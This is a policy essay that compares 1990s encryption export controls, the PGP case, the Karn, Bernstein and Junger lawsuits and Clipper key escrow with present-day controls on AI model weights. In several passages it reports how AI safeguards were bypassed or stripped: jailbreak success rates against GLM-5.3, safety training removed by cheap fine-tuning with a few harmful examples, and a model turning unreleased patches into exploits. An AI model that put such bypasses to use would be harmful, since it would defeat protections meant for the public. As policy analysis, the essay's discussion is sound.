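Foreign AI models are harder to compare with American ones than foreign encryption products were. The foreign products of 1993 often used exactly the same cipher as the American ones, and a stronger cipher adds no secrecy to a message that eavesdroppers already cannot read. AI models keep improving, so a foreign model that matches the best American one in January may be well behind by December. Researchers therefore measure the difference as a lag, which is how long ago a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first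 reached the score of the best open-weight model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far open-weight models lagged closed ones on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Earlier flagship releases were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out.

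These figures are historical and do not show when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led on that day with 368. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October Epoch AI analysis by Barry, reports a longer lag in hacking, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests and gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This difference may arise because developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public.

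Foreign models do not always lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with an American model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 in hacking. AISI's July estimate of the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

### What a few months are worth

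In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before Zhipu's GLM-5.3 offered a similar ability to everyone about five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

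A head start in finding software flaws protects users only if the software's maker fixes the flaws and users install the fixes. In an October 2026 experiment included in Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

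A month of lag matters more when capabilities improve faster. When progress is slow, a model five months behind is nearly as good as the best. AISI observed some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After a jump like that, the best model can attack a network on its own and one five months behind cannot. The delay is temporary, because once an open-weight model reaches that dangerous level, everyone has it and no government can recall it.

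The lag affects a rule against training differently. A national ban on training models would achieve little if models of the same level could already be downloaded. If a rule forbade only training models well beyond the present frontier, the open-weight models of December 2026 would not be substitutes for them. The rule would still fail if a foreign developer trained such a model and released it.

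### Foreign suppliers under constraint

To control every source of encryption in 1999, a government would have needed the cooperation of at least 35 others. There are far fewer suppliers near the AI frontier. The leading open-weight models in these measurements in 2026 came from a handful of companies, nearly all of them Chinese. American law can't reach those companies, but Beijing could order them to keep their weights private if it came to think the models were dangerous or too valuable to give away.

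A government's power to restrict exports matters only if the government uses it. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that all the major countries producing commercial encryption controlled exports to some extent. Yet Walker's orders from abroad arrived within days, and a distributor told him that the German product needed no further approval for sale in the United States. American policy on open-weight models has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

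A supplier may also voluntarily limit a model's capabilities. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). But on three simulated networks, Britain's AISI still found the model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

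The need for chips is a tighter constraint, at least until China can make enough of its own, whereas no foreign encryption company needed American permission to keep producing. The Chinese commentator She Zongming's article on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), describes the country's laboratories as short of computing power and money. He writes that they released only fast, cheap models and no flagships between late July and October 2026. Lewis thinks the restrictions on encryption backfired, and he expects those on chips to do the same by pushing China to build a stronger industry.

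Chinese developers may depend on the American models they compete with. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A lull in Chinese flagship releases followed new defences against distillation, and some people took it as proof that Chinese developers rely on the practice. One commentator disagrees, because Kimi K3.1 Pro improved despite the defences, and its developer, Moonshot, attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design work. To the extent that distillation explains why Chinese models trail American ones so closely, American companies can widen the gap by guarding access to their models. American encryption companies could not slow foreign rivals that way, because a rival needed only a published cipher.

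## Copying and publication, from PGP to model weights

Foreigners could get some American encryption for free. A programmer could write a strong program and put the code on a network, and once copies had gone abroad, officials could not recall them. The American government opened a criminal investigation over one such program, PGP, and three people who wanted to publish code sued over the licensing rules. Some AI developers now publish model weights in much the same way, while others keep the weights on machines they control, where a government order can still stop people using them.

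### Pretty Good Privacy

Philip Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP, a free program that gave anyone public-key encryption. Jarvis and Martin trace the rush to a US Senate bill to which Joe Biden, then a senator, had added language saying that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. In June 1991 somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups.

No American law stopped Zimmermann from giving PGP to other Americans, and he said he meant it only for them. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told reporters that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement and never deliberately exported it (The Irish Times, *Zimmermann case dropped*). Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put it on the Internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996), but it quickly spread abroad.

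US Customs opened a formal investigation early in 1993, two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin think the timing may not be a coincidence, since a free program with no spare key for the police was an obstacle to that plan, but nobody knows who, if anyone, prompted Customs to act. A conviction might have established that putting a program online counted as exporting it. Because Americans and foreigners read the same sites, the government could then have slowed the spread of encryption at home, where it had no direct power to restrict it.

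PGP's source code also came out as a book. The website Phreak FM (2026) explains that a reader abroad could buy it, scan the pages with text-recognition software and have a working program within hours. It suggests that the government dropped the case to avoid arguing in court that printed pages were munitions. That is doubtful, because the investigation concerned the 1991 posting, and the State Department had already decided in March 1994 that another book full of cipher code was free to export.

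On 11 January 1996 William Keane, an assistant US attorney in San Jose, wrote to Dubois that his office would not prosecute Zimmermann over the Usenet posting. Dubois (1996) sent the text of the letter to a cryptography mailing list the next day. Keane gave reporters no reason for the decision and stressed that the law had not changed. Anyone who later posted an encryption program therefore ran the same risk as Zimmermann and had no court ruling to go by.

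Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from the dispute in early 2021, and several who had worked in or advised the government remembered PGP as a minor matter. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called it "background noise". He and his colleagues doubted that programs written outside companies would win much of the market, and thought commercial products were the real threat to intelligence gathering. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, thought PGP had no effect on the government's plans because it was far too hard for the average person to use. According to Stewart Baker, the NSA would gladly have settled for a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program.

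These memories are a quarter of a century old, come from people with reputations to defend, and are hard to reconcile with a three-year criminal investigation. Baker also said that PGP "was the beginning", so somebody worried about what might follow. But the memories match the official reasoning the National Research Council reported at the time, since PGP reached the foreigners who were determined to have it and few others.

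### Karn's diskette

In February 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. The book had sold about 15,000 copies by then, more than 1,500 of them overseas. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classed the diskette as a defence article.

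He appealed twice within the department. Officials were supposed to answer such appeals in 30 days, according to Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case - Detailed History* (1999). They took 119 days to refuse the first and 190 to refuse the second.

Karn sued in September 1995 and lost the following March. Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list, so he considered only whether the decision violated the Constitution. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered source code. Because the government was not trying to suppress any idea on the diskette, he ruled in its favor under the lenient test that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test the government must have the power to make the rule, the rule must further an important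 interest, and it must restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad, so the rule protected nothing. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He also thought it rational to treat the diskette differently from the book, because Karn conceded that getting the printed code into a computer took more time and effort than using the diskette.

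The government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list on 30 December 1996, eleven days before the appeal court heard Karn's case. The appeal judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. In November 1997 Commerce also refused to allow the diskette's export. A new judge agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence, which Richey had thought unnecessary. But in January 2000 Commerce revised its rules, and in practice published source code could be exported freely. Karn explains in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2010) that he then let the court dismiss the suit as moot, with nothing left to decide.

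### Bernstein and the licence to publish

The government restricted the export of ciphers but not of hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, noticed this and wrote a small program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher, so anyone with Snuffle and a legally exported hash function could encrypt data. After several years of failing to get permission to publish Snuffle, he sued the State Department in February 1995 with the EFF's support.

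In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* and ruled that source code was speech. According to an Electronic Frontier Foundation press release (1996), no American court had ruled this under the First Amendment before. On 9 December she ruled on the rules themselves, holding that requiring a licence for this kind of speech was an unlawful prior restraint (Patel, 1996). A prior restraint makes people get permission before they speak, and American courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards.

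By that date President Clinton had already ordered the transfer to Commerce, so the rules she struck down would have applied for only three more weeks. Bernstein challenged the new rules, and in August 1997 Patel held that they were unconstitutional too, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. She forbade the government to enforce them against him, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

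In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld her judgment on narrower grounds. Judge Fletcher, writing for the panel, objected that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" to refuse, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

That opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it and ordered a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government freed most published source code from export controls, and the case returned to the lower court. At a hearing in October 2002 the government backed away from its own rules, and the judge later dismissed the case because no live dispute was left.

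### Junger's classroom

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. In 1993 he wrote a short encryption program, Twiddle, to show his students, and he repeatedly asked officials whether the export rules covered it without getting a clear answer. *Junger v. Christopher*, an unsigned draft court order from 1996, describes how this limited him. He made students certify that they were American citizens or permanent residents. When a programmer at Oxford posted a short program that did the same job as Twiddle, Junger could not post his own in reply. In May 1996 his dean asked for the course materials on behalf of a colleague in China, and Junger refused. The draft presumably reflects what Junger's lawyers asked the court to find, so it gives his side.

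Accounts conflict on what happened next. Jarvis and Martin report that Judge Nugent granted Junger an injunction in late 1996 and declared the munitions rules unconstitutional. The passages they quote from Nugent appear almost word for word in the draft order, which has blanks for the date and the judge's signature. Nugent probably never signed it. The appeal court's later history of the case mentions no injunction, and the lower-court judge who decided the case ruled against Junger.

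That judge, James Gwin, held in July 1998 that source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect its export. *Peter Junger v. William M. Daley*, Samson's summary of the decision, quotes his finding that encryption software is "especially functional rather than expressive". Gwin also applied the draft-card test and found that the rules passed. By the end of 1998, two trial judges had upheld the controls and one had rejected them, a better record for the government than Jarvis and Martin's account implies.

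Junger had meanwhile asked the Commerce Department about five programs, and it told him four needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but he would need a licence to export it as an electronic file if it contained the controlled code.

Junger appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. It ruled in April 2000, three months after the Commerce Department had revised its export rules. Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code and reversed Gwin's decision. He left undecided whether the export rules were valid, writing that the evidence did not settle whether national security outweighed the free exchange of encryption code. He sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Junger could still challenge the amended rules. Junger settled "rather than risking our victory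 in the 6th Circuit", he said in remarks carried by LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*.

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to export | Trial court | Appeal court | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | Diskette with source code from a textbook | Government won, March 1996 | Sent back because the rules had changed, January 1997 | Moot after the January 2000 rules |
| Bernstein | Snuffle, a program that turns a hash function into a cipher | Bernstein won, December 1996 and August 1997 | Bernstein won, May 1999; court withdrew the opinion in September | Judge dismissed it after an October 2002 hearing |
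| Junger | Teaching programs on his website | Government won, July 1998 | Code is speech; validity of the rules undecided, April 2000 | Settled |

In June 2000 Karn took comfort in two appeal court rulings that the First Amendment protected source code. Only one of those rulings still stood, because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion. All three men had asked whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption code, and no appeal court ever gave a lasting answer.

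### Speech and function

Government lawyers conceded to the Sixth Circuit that source code can convey ideas about cryptography. Programmers explain a cipher to each other most precisely by showing the code. Gwin objected that source code also performs the encryption, much like the circuitry inside a telephone, whereas a cook who reads a recipe still has to cook. He reasoned that people nearly always export source code for that function. The comparison is a little unfair to Junger, because source code does nothing until another program, a compiler, translates it into instructions a computer can run.

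Judge Martin agreed that code has a function, but he reasoned that First Amendment protection depends on whether people use the code to exchange ideas. A court should consider what the code can do only later, when it decides how far the government may regulate it. He compared code to musical scores, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

In Karn's case, Richey assumed that code is speech but still ruled for the government, because he accepted the president's judgement about the harm. Martin's test was harder for the government to meet. It would have had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way", although Martin accepted that national security could still prevail. Foreign availability made no difference to Richey's ruling, but it could be decisive under Martin's test, since keeping one American's code off the Internet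 does little good if foreigners can already download equivalent code elsewhere.

Fletcher objected to the lack of limits on the officials who applied the rule, and that objection would have applied even to a rule with a good purpose. A government could meet it and keep the licence by setting deadlines for officials, requiring them to give reasons, and letting applicants go to court.

### Weights that anyone can download

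A company that publishes model weights puts a file online for others to copy, as somebody did with PGP in 1991, though the file is much larger. Kimi K3's weights, at 2.8 terabytes, would take about six hours to download at a gigabit per second. The developer can take down its download page, and Hugging Face, a site that hosted more than two million public models in 2025, can delete its own copy, but neither can delete the copies on other people's disks.

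In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that no single country can contain published weights. He thinks that restricting access mainly pushes users towards unsupervised suppliers and private machines. He also disputes that downloads are the main danger. He cites researchers who undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service, using ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples do the same to models generally, within minutes.

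OpenAI can close the customer's account, tighten the service or withdraw it, but Moonshot cannot do anything about a copy of its model on a stranger's computer. Gomes is more persuasive on the narrower point that computing thresholds will not catch people who strip out a model's safeguards. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, but removing safeguards takes too little computing to reach any such threshold.

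The officials who dismissed PGP were reassured by how few people would bother to use it. That reasoning applies less well to published models, because free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. The largest models need expensive machines, but a hosting company can buy the machines and sell access to everyone. Officials can order a hosting company in their own country to stop, which puts some limit on mass use. They have no similar control over a capable group with its own machines, and one such group could be enough to cause some kinds of harm, such as an attack on a power grid.

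Publishing a model's weights also makes AI training harder to police. People who want a slightly more capable model can train those weights further, which usually takes much less computing than starting from scratch and is therefore easier to hide.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models but not published weights. A laboratory might therefore have needed a licence to send its model to a single foreign data centre, while a rival published a comparable model for the whole world. Karn had complained about a similar inconsistency between the treatment of paper and diskette.

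That line had a practical basis, because officials can license a file effectively only while everyone who holds a copy has something to lose by disobeying. The weights of a closed model sit in a limited number of data centres, whose owners will want other licences later. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and officials can no longer enforce the rule.

The Clinton administration's 1996 rule covered published encryption software too, so officials had to defend in court a system in which a professor needed permission to put code on his own website. A rule limited to unpublished weights avoids most of that legal fight because nobody needs permission to publish. But it leaves a large loophole, since a developer can avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights.

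The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main obligations, so the rule provides no evidence about how well licensing model weights would have worked.

### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general release with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some safeguards lifted. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching both models off for all customers. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent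 the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic could act within hours because its customers never have a copy of the weights. A customer's software sends a question over the Internet to computers that run the model for Anthropic, and only the answer comes back. The company can withdraw the model by no longer answering, and products built on it then stop working. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, it could have obeyed the letter in full and people everywhere would have gone on using the model.

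The directive was blunt because it restricted access by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's client note, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The note describes how hard it is to keep foreigners out, because companies build models into sales tools and programming software that send requests automatically, and an employee may use a controlled model without ever logging in to it. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, which is why Junger screened his students. Junger had only a classroom of students to check, but Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it cut off the Americans too.

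Anthropic understood the government to fear that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Encryption vendors had made the same argument about foreign products in the 1990s. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the letter gave outsiders no details of the government's concern to weigh against it.

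On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Access began to return the next day. Encryption vendors made similar bargains when they changed a product to get a licence, but Anthropic's product was already on sale and earning money when the talks began, which gave the government more leverage.

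An order of this kind works only on a company that the government can reach, and only while that company has the sole copies of the weights. Someone who stole the weights could keep running them after the official service had closed. The directive barred foreigners from using two finished models, but nothing in its reported terms prevented Anthropic from training a stronger one during the 18 days those models were unavailable.

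### Whether weights are speech

If a future American rule required a licence to publish weights, a developer would probably cite the appeal ruling in Junger's case. Judge Martin protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and nobody uses weights that way. Printed at two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's weights would fill nearly 1.9 billion pages, and someone who read them all would not learn how the model works. Researchers do study weights, using a great deal of computing, but they investigate them much as a biologist investigates a cell.

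Weights look more like compiled code, the form of a program that a machine runs directly, than like source code. Neither Patel's 1997 ruling nor Gwin's gave compiled code any protection. A developer might answer that publishing weights lets other scientists check and build on its results, and that scientific publication is speech even when the data are unreadable without a computer. That seems a reasonable argument for some protection, but it has not been tested in court the way Karn, Bernstein and Junger tested the argument about source code.

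Even if publication were protected as speech, the government could still try to justify the rule. Under Richey's approach, it would probably succeed by pointing to a danger that the president had identified. Under Martin's, it would have to explain how stopping an American company from publishing would help when Chinese companies publish models a few months behind the best. This would be easier for a model far ahead of anything available than for one in the middle of the field. A licence that officials could refuse without giving reasons would also invite Fletcher's objection. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June 2026, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in statute. It complied, however, and made no claim about free speech in its statement.

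The speech argument is weakest against limits on training itself, because running thousands of chips for months is an industrial activity and a rule against it does not stop anyone from saying or publishing anything. The argument is strongest for papers and code that explain how to train a model, which are close to what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. American officials would therefore find it hard to keep training methods from people who plan to train a model in secret, though those people would still have to obtain the chips.

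## Key escrow and the Clipper chip

Export licences kept strong encryption out of many products, but Americans could lawfully have it in the United States. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would offer the public strong encryption on condition that the government held a copy of every key, which police could use with legal authority. This arrangement is called key escrow. Stewart Baker told Jarvis and Martin that Vice President Al Gore had thought every other option required unsatisfying compromises and that this one solved the problem "elegantly".

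### A telephone the police could not tap

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone's base and handset and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who worked at the company's research laboratory, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials feared that criminals would buy the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. AT&T recalled the DES models, and in return the government promised to buy a large number of the new ones, which cost more than $1,000 each.

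The new chip ran Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Its 80-bit keys had about 17 million (2^24) times as many possible values as DES keys. The NSA released Skipjack only in tamper-resistant chips, so that nobody could use the cipher without the escrow feature. One licensed company, Mykotronx, made the chips.

Skipjack was secret, so outsiders could not check it for hidden weaknesses. The government instead let a small panel of civilian experts, led by Dorothy Denning, examine it. According to Kehl and colleagues, the panel found no significant risk of a shortcut attack and predicted that it would take 36 years for trying every Skipjack key to become as cheap as trying every DES key was in 1993. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, and each extra bit doubles the work, so the prediction holds if computing costs halve every 18 months. Critics objected far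 more to the spare keys than to the cipher.

### How the chip kept a spare key

Mykotronx's chips each had a serial number and a secret 80-bit *unit key*, and every chip also contained the same *family key*. The government split its copy of each unit key into two shares and gave one to the Treasury Department and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. A call between two Clipper telephones then went like this:

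1. The telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key for that call, the *session key*.
2. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key.
3. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data so that the receiving chip could detect a wrong or altered field.
4. It encrypted all 128 bits with the family key. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field, which the telephone sent ahead of the conversation.
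5. The receiving chip checked the field and would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.

Police authorized to listen to a call would record it along with the field. They would decrypt the field with the family key to find the serial number, then take that number and their legal papers to the two agencies. Each agency would return its share of the unit key. The full unit key had a 1 wherever the bits of the two shares differed and a 0 wherever they matched. Police could then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

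Each share of a properly split key is as long as the key itself and reveals nothing about it alone, so a corrupt official at one agency could not eavesdrop on anyone. But a chip's unit key stayed the same for every call. Once police had it, they were technically able to decrypt everything that chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt, whatever dates the court order gave.

### Blaze's 42 minutes

The NSA was keen to explain its design. After a briefing at Bell Laboratories, it let Blaze and a colleague post their notes on Usenet, then invited Blaze to its headquarters. He left with permission to publish whatever he found and with sample cards that plugged into a computer and contained a close relative of the Clipper chip.

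Blaze investigated what prevented someone from using Skipjack while sending a useless access field. The cards rejected a field left over from an earlier session or one with even a single altered bit. But the receiving chip had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it could test only the checksum, not whether the field contained the real session key.

A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. The sender's chip could perform the same test as the receiver's, so a cheating sender could feed it random strings until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. The receiver's chip would accept it too, and the two chips would communicate normally. Police who decrypted the field would find random digits instead of the serial number and session key.

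Blaze reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that each trial took about 38 milliseconds. An average search therefore took 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Half of all searches would end within 29 minutes, and about one in seven would take more than 83. Sixty cards working together would cut the average to about 42 seconds.

The search was too slow for telephone calls, because the callers choose the session key as the call begins and a cheat cannot start searching earlier. The delay hardly mattered for email and stored files. Blaze wrote a file encryption program that ran the search in the background. He expected that people with no special skill could install such a modification, and that it would spread over the Internet as pirated software did.

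Two people who wanted to keep the police from decrypting their messages had easier methods. They could encrypt the access field, or have the receiving chip generate its own field so that the sender never had to send one. Blaze thought the 42-minute search more damaging because the forged field it produced worked with an honest user's device. Supporters of the chip had argued that even terrorists would need Clipper equipment to talk to banks and suppliers who used it. With a forged field, terrorists could talk to them and the police could not decrypt the messages.

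The table shows how long one card would take to find a false field under each repair Blaze considered, assuming his figure of 38 milliseconds per trial unless the repair changes it.

| Design | Average search with one card | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 42 minutes | |
| Each test takes two seconds | 36 hours | Lawful calls take longer to connect, and a cheat can add more cards |
| 32-bit checksum, with 16 bits fewer of the session key in the field | 5 years | Police must search for the 16 missing bits at every wiretap |
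| 64-bit checksum in a longer field | 22 billion years | Manufacturers must redesign the chips and the products that use them |

A chip could also disable itself after receiving too many false fields, but then anyone who could put noise on a telephone line could disable an honest user's equipment.

In June 1994, NIST replied that the government's "basic design objective" had been met, since users got very secure communications and police could still carry out lawful wiretaps. Blaze's timings supported this for telephone calls, the chip's main purpose. But Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* later showed that a cheat could attach one device's genuine law enforcement access field to another device's messages. This required no search, so it worked during a live call.

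Historians disagree about how much the flaw mattered. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final death blow to Clipper. None of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees named it as the deciding factor, and the government was still promoting escrow three years later. Blaze himself thinks escrow would have failed even with a sound chip, because encryption was becoming software that cost almost nothing to add to a product, and Clipper turned it back into expensive hardware.

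### From government agencies to private key holders

Moving escrow into software avoided the cost of the chip. In the usual design, a program encrypts the session key twice, once for the recipient and once with the public key of an *escrow agent*, a third party that the government has certified. It sends both encrypted copies with the message. If police present a court order, the agent uses its private key to recover the session key. The method needs no secret cipher or special factory. However, software is easier to modify than a tamper-resistant chip, and a user can remove the escrow by deleting the agent's copy of the key. Frankel and Yung found attacks on Clipper and on an early software design from Trusted Information Systems, Walker's company.

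On 12 July 1996 the White House announced a version of key escrow in which "trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and officials now called it key recovery. Bruce McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that the administration marketed it as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys and need a way back into their own files, and that it then became "just a matter of who holds the keys".

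Gore added an incentive in October. Companies that committed to building and selling products with key recovery could export products with 56-bit keys after one government review, instead of being held to 40 bits. The offer would last two years, after which only products with key recovery could exceed 40 bits. Licences ran for six months at a time, so a company that made no progress could lose its permission to export.

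Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that month, and it grew to more than fifty. An official in Gore's office said the government had "a critical mass" of companies willing to cooperate, but it is unclear how many intended to follow through. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that the proposal was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives, though his company belonged to the alliance. He later recalled that some members wanted to help and others did not want to say no.

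The bargain encouraged this ambiguity. A company got its export licence immediately in exchange for a product it would have to sell later. The government could check development plans every six months, but it could not make foreign customers buy the product.

### The experts' case against escrow

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Diffie and Schneier, set out the technical objections in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). Several worked for companies such as AT&T, Microsoft and Sun. The group examined the consequences of what police wanted every product to do, rather than any particular product. Police wanted access to both communications and stored files, without the user's knowledge, across nearly all encryption in use. The Commerce Department's rules also required the holder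 of the keys to answer a request within two hours, at any time of day.

Businesses wanted something much more modest. A company might need to open the files of an employee who had lost a key or left, and a local copy of the key was enough for that. It had no reason to keep the key to a telephone call, because if a key fails during a call, the two telephones agree on another.

Abelson and colleagues thought that meeting the police requirements would create several new problems:

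- *A target.* Whoever held the keys would have a collection worth a great deal to thieves and foreign spies. In the simplest designs, every user's program encrypted session keys with the same public key, so a thief who stole one private key could read everyone's messages. Several commercial products worked in almost exactly this way.
- *Insiders.* Staff might sell keys or give in to blackmail. A user would normally be the first to notice misuse, but the system had to hide each recovery from the user.
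- *Old messages.* Two telephones can destroy the session key when a call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording of it, even by stealing later keys. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. Escrow removes it, because the means of decryption must survive for as long as police might want it.
- *Scale.* The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. For each request, a key holder would have to confirm the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates covered, then find the right key, send it securely and record what it had done. An impostor who stole one officer's electronic signature could use it to request many other people's keys.
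- *Cost.* Key holders would need trusted staff around the clock, and would have to guard old keys for years through bankruptcies and takeovers. The group thought that a worldwide system might cost many billions of dollars but offered no detailed estimate.

In a new preface a year later, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) pointed out that the government's export specifications dealt only with the easier half of the problem. The specifications tested whether police could recover a key when entitled to it, but did not explain how to stop anyone else from doing so.

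The same people, with a few additions, returned to the question in *Keys under doormats* (2015), after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron had called for access to encrypted messages and devices. By then companies were rapidly adopting forward secrecy. Many also used encryption in which a single key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it, so anyone with an escrowed copy of the key could forge messages as well as read them.

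"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper, gave examples of outsiders exploiting surveillance access built for the police. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers tapped about a hundred senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through the wiretapping feature of a Vodafone telephone exchange. Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

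These systems did not hold escrowed encryption keys, so the cases support the prediction only by analogy. Nobody had operated an escrow system on anything like the planned scale, so neither side could point to a record of success or failure. Abelson and colleagues made a strong case that escrow would be expensive and would weaken security, but they deliberately left the benefits to police out of their study, so it did not address whether those benefits justified the expense and the weaker security.

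Whether Clipper made users more secure depends on what it is compared with. NIST defended it by pointing out that most Americans' calls had almost no protection. A Clipper telephone was far more private than an ordinary one. Its 80-bit keys were also much longer than the 40-bit keys that American firms could usually export, and the government was willing to let Clipper products be exported freely. The expert group compared escrowed encryption with the same encryption without escrow, and on that comparison escrow could only make users less secure. Clipper's defenders had the stronger argument only while strong encryption without escrow was hard to get.

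### What the defenders replied

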